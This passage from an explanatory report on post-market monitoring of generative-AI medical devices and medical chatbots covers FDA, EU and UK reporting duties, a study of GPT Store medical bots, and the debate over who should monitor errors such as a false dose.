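According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's 2026 discussion paper describes three possible forms of monitoring: repeating the tests from before release, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward.

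There is a good case for that exchange because no affordable test before release can show that severe errors are rarer than one in 100,000. Innolitics supports it because a study before release covers only one version of the model, while monitoring continues through later changes. But the first patients would bear more of the risk, and the exchange would protect later ones only if the FDA could enforce the monitoring. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but been reluctant to make them, and that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

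The discussion paper also covers how much control the FDA should have over changes to a device. This matters for the false dose because correcting it with a new prompt or source document would change the device. If every repair needed approval first, patients could keep receiving a known error while the company waited. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain kinds of change. The agency also asks how device makers should detect changes to a model that another company supplies.

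The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the page that introduces it, and it leaves open whether the agency has the necessary powers. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every device maker to collect and analyze safety data throughout a product's life. The maker must write a surveillance plan that includes indicators and threshold values for reassessing the device's benefits and risks. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so its maker must also update a safety report at least every two years, or every year for the riskier classes.

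A maker must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include those that might have led to serious harm, so the maker might have to report the false dose even if no child had taken it. The maker must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The surveillance plan must specify the statistical method in advance, but the regulation does not set a minimum number of outputs to review.

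The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze performance data systematically under a written plan, which device makers can combine with the plan they already have. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. For medical devices, this reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because makers already report injuries under the device rules.

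Neither article applies to these devices yet. The EU amended the AI Act in a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients, and August 2, 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. These products include medical devices, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

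### United Kingdom

New surveillance rules for medical devices took effect in Great Britain on June 16, 2025. Device makers must have a surveillance plan, look for trends and investigate serious incidents. The deadlines for reporting incidents match the EU's and are usually 15 days. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also runs the AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators test how device rules should apply to new AI products. Its pilot included SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The Airlock can help the agency work out what good monitoring involves, but it imposes no duties on companies outside the program.

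The company's duties after it confirms the false dose therefore depend on the country and on how it sells the product.

| Product | Duty under device law |
|---|---|
| Device in the US | Report within 30 days if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Device in the EU or Great Britain | Report within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases |
| Clinicians' tool that meets all four US conditions | None in the US |
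| General chatbot that its developer does not intend for medical use | Usually none |

### Chatbots that nobody sells as devices

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, which regulators judge partly from its marketing. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing rashes is selling a device, but one that sells a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis can argue that its product isn't a device, even if millions of people ask it about rashes. If both products give parents the same wrong dose, the danger is the same, but only the first company clearly has to report the error.

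Innolitics reports that, under its discussion paper, the FDA would judge how strongly an answer directs someone to act by the answer's substance. Adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would therefore not make the answer less directive. This test concerns the risk of software that is already a device, so the FDA would first have to treat the chatbot's medical answers as a device function.

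EU law covers part of this gap. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, including serious harm to health. But they have no duty to measure how often a model gives dangerous medical answers, and if they don't look for injuries, they will have few to report.

Liu and Liu want regulators to base oversight on what a system enables people to do instead of how its developer describes it. Oversight would then cover chatbots that recommend treatments, regardless of their terms of use. Regulators would find it harder to decide where such oversight stops, since a general model can answer some medical questions in almost any product that contains it.

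### Thousands of custom medical bots

Responsibility is even less clear for custom bots. In OpenAI's GPT Store, anyone can publish a version of ChatGPT with its own name, instructions and tools. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical bots there in January 2026. One creator had published 690 of them. About 86% of the bots had fewer than 100 conversations each, while 15 had at least 100,000. Users had left no ratings for 91% of the bots.

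The researchers tested 1,500 bots: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the usage ranking and 250 from the bottom. They asked each bot the same diagnostic exam question five times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. About 25% of the bots scored 0.8 or lower. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy, as 25% of the most popular group, 22% of the middle group and 30% of the bottom group scored below 0.8. Among the 1,000 most popular bots, neither the number of conversations nor the number of good or bad reviews correlated meaningfully with the score.

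A bot could score below 0.8 without hallucinating, because the score also depended on completeness and citation quality. Five bots scored zero because they refused to give medical advice, which may have been the safest response. People who checked 300 of the bots agreed with the automated scores more than 90% of the time, but exam questions still provide little evidence about how a bot answers real patients.

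Ogundoyin and colleagues also used a judge model to compare the bots' names, descriptions and suggested questions with OpenAI's usage policies. It rated 49.8% of the bots as probable violations, and 54.3% of the most popular group. The ratings were based on the bots' listings, so they show what the bots offered to do, not whether anyone was harmed.

Of the 170 bots that could send information to outside services, 97 (57%) had no accessible privacy policy, so a patient might type in a diagnosis without being able to find out who would receive it.

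If one of these bots gave the false dose, the cause could be its author's instructions or OpenAI's model. The author may be a hobbyist with no medical staff. OpenAI runs the store and the model, so it is better placed to search conversations, remove a bot or fix an error that affects thousands of bots. A law that placed all monitoring duties on the author would therefore accomplish little.

### Whether to require monitoring

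The FDA received more than 100 comments on its 2025 request, and MedTech Dive found them divided. The American Hospital Association wanted monitoring requirements for manufacturers, scaled to each device's risk, because hospitals can't easily see inside a vendor's model and some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor one. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. Patients asked for public results, notice when a model changes, and measures of harms that standard reports miss, such as extra appointments and distress.

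Healthcare providers repeated the demand in October 2026, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This is true of the technical work, but developers also have a reason to choose the measure that makes their tools look best. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's reported fall in flagged health answers or Pieces Technologies' advertised hallucination rate.

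Liu and Liu therefore call for independent safety evaluation. To estimate an error rate, an evaluator would need a random sample of real answers, which only the developer can provide. Testing the model from outside, through its programming interface, is a poor substitute because Pu and colleagues found that the interface can behave differently from the public product.

Device companies oppose universal monitoring requirements. AdvaMed, their trade group, told the FDA that existing quality rules provide for surveillance, and that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, might need no monitoring after release. That argument is weak for language models, because a locked model can repeat the same wrong dose for years, and a correct answer can become wrong when a guideline changes.

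Coleman and Pencina make a stronger case for limited duties. They warn that badly designed rules could delay useful devices and raise costs without making patients safer, and that expensive monitoring would favor rich hospitals over poor ones. They would focus monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of meaningful harm. If a device's outputs may shift as its data changes, they would have the maker's original tests repeated, at growing intervals as long as the results stayed stable. If the unpredictability is built into the model, they would have hospitals record the model's errors and safety events during use.

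A language model that answers clinical questions would usually fall into the second group because it chooses its words partly at random. This targeted plan would therefore cover many of the tools that worry supporters of broader rules. But participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations to lead companies to join. Those fears could also discourage a company from looking for errors that a patient's lawyer might later use against it.

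The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Delay harms patients if a tool prevents more harm than it causes. For example, if monitoring costs had kept AI Consult out of Penda Health's clinics, patients would have lost the corrections it prompted. But evidence that one tool helps does not justify exempting others that nobody has measured.

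Privacy is a serious objection to giving outsiders copies of patients' conversations. The objection is weaker if approved reviewers work inside the company's systems and take away only counts, as in the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Coleman and Pencina propose a similar registry in which hospitals share anonymous summaries with one another, the manufacturer and the FDA. Someone would still have to read private conversations to decide which answers were wrong, and patients should know this.

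The AHA supports monitoring, but it wanted the FDA to concentrate on devices for diagnosis and treatment rather than decision support. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the AHA also wanted new standards to apply only to AI-enabled medical devices. Both limits would reduce the burden on hospitals, but they would leave out important products, including many question-answering tools for clinicians and nearly all general chatbots.

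Cost is a good reason to scale the duty to monitor with the number of users. Liu and Liu include that number among their measures of risk, along with the severity of possible harm. Reviewing 4,000 answers a month takes about 133 hours, which is less than one full-time clinician works. OpenAI could easily afford that for ChatGPT, but the developer of a bot with 50 conversations could not. For small bots, the company that runs the store could review a pooled sample and check the most popular ones separately.
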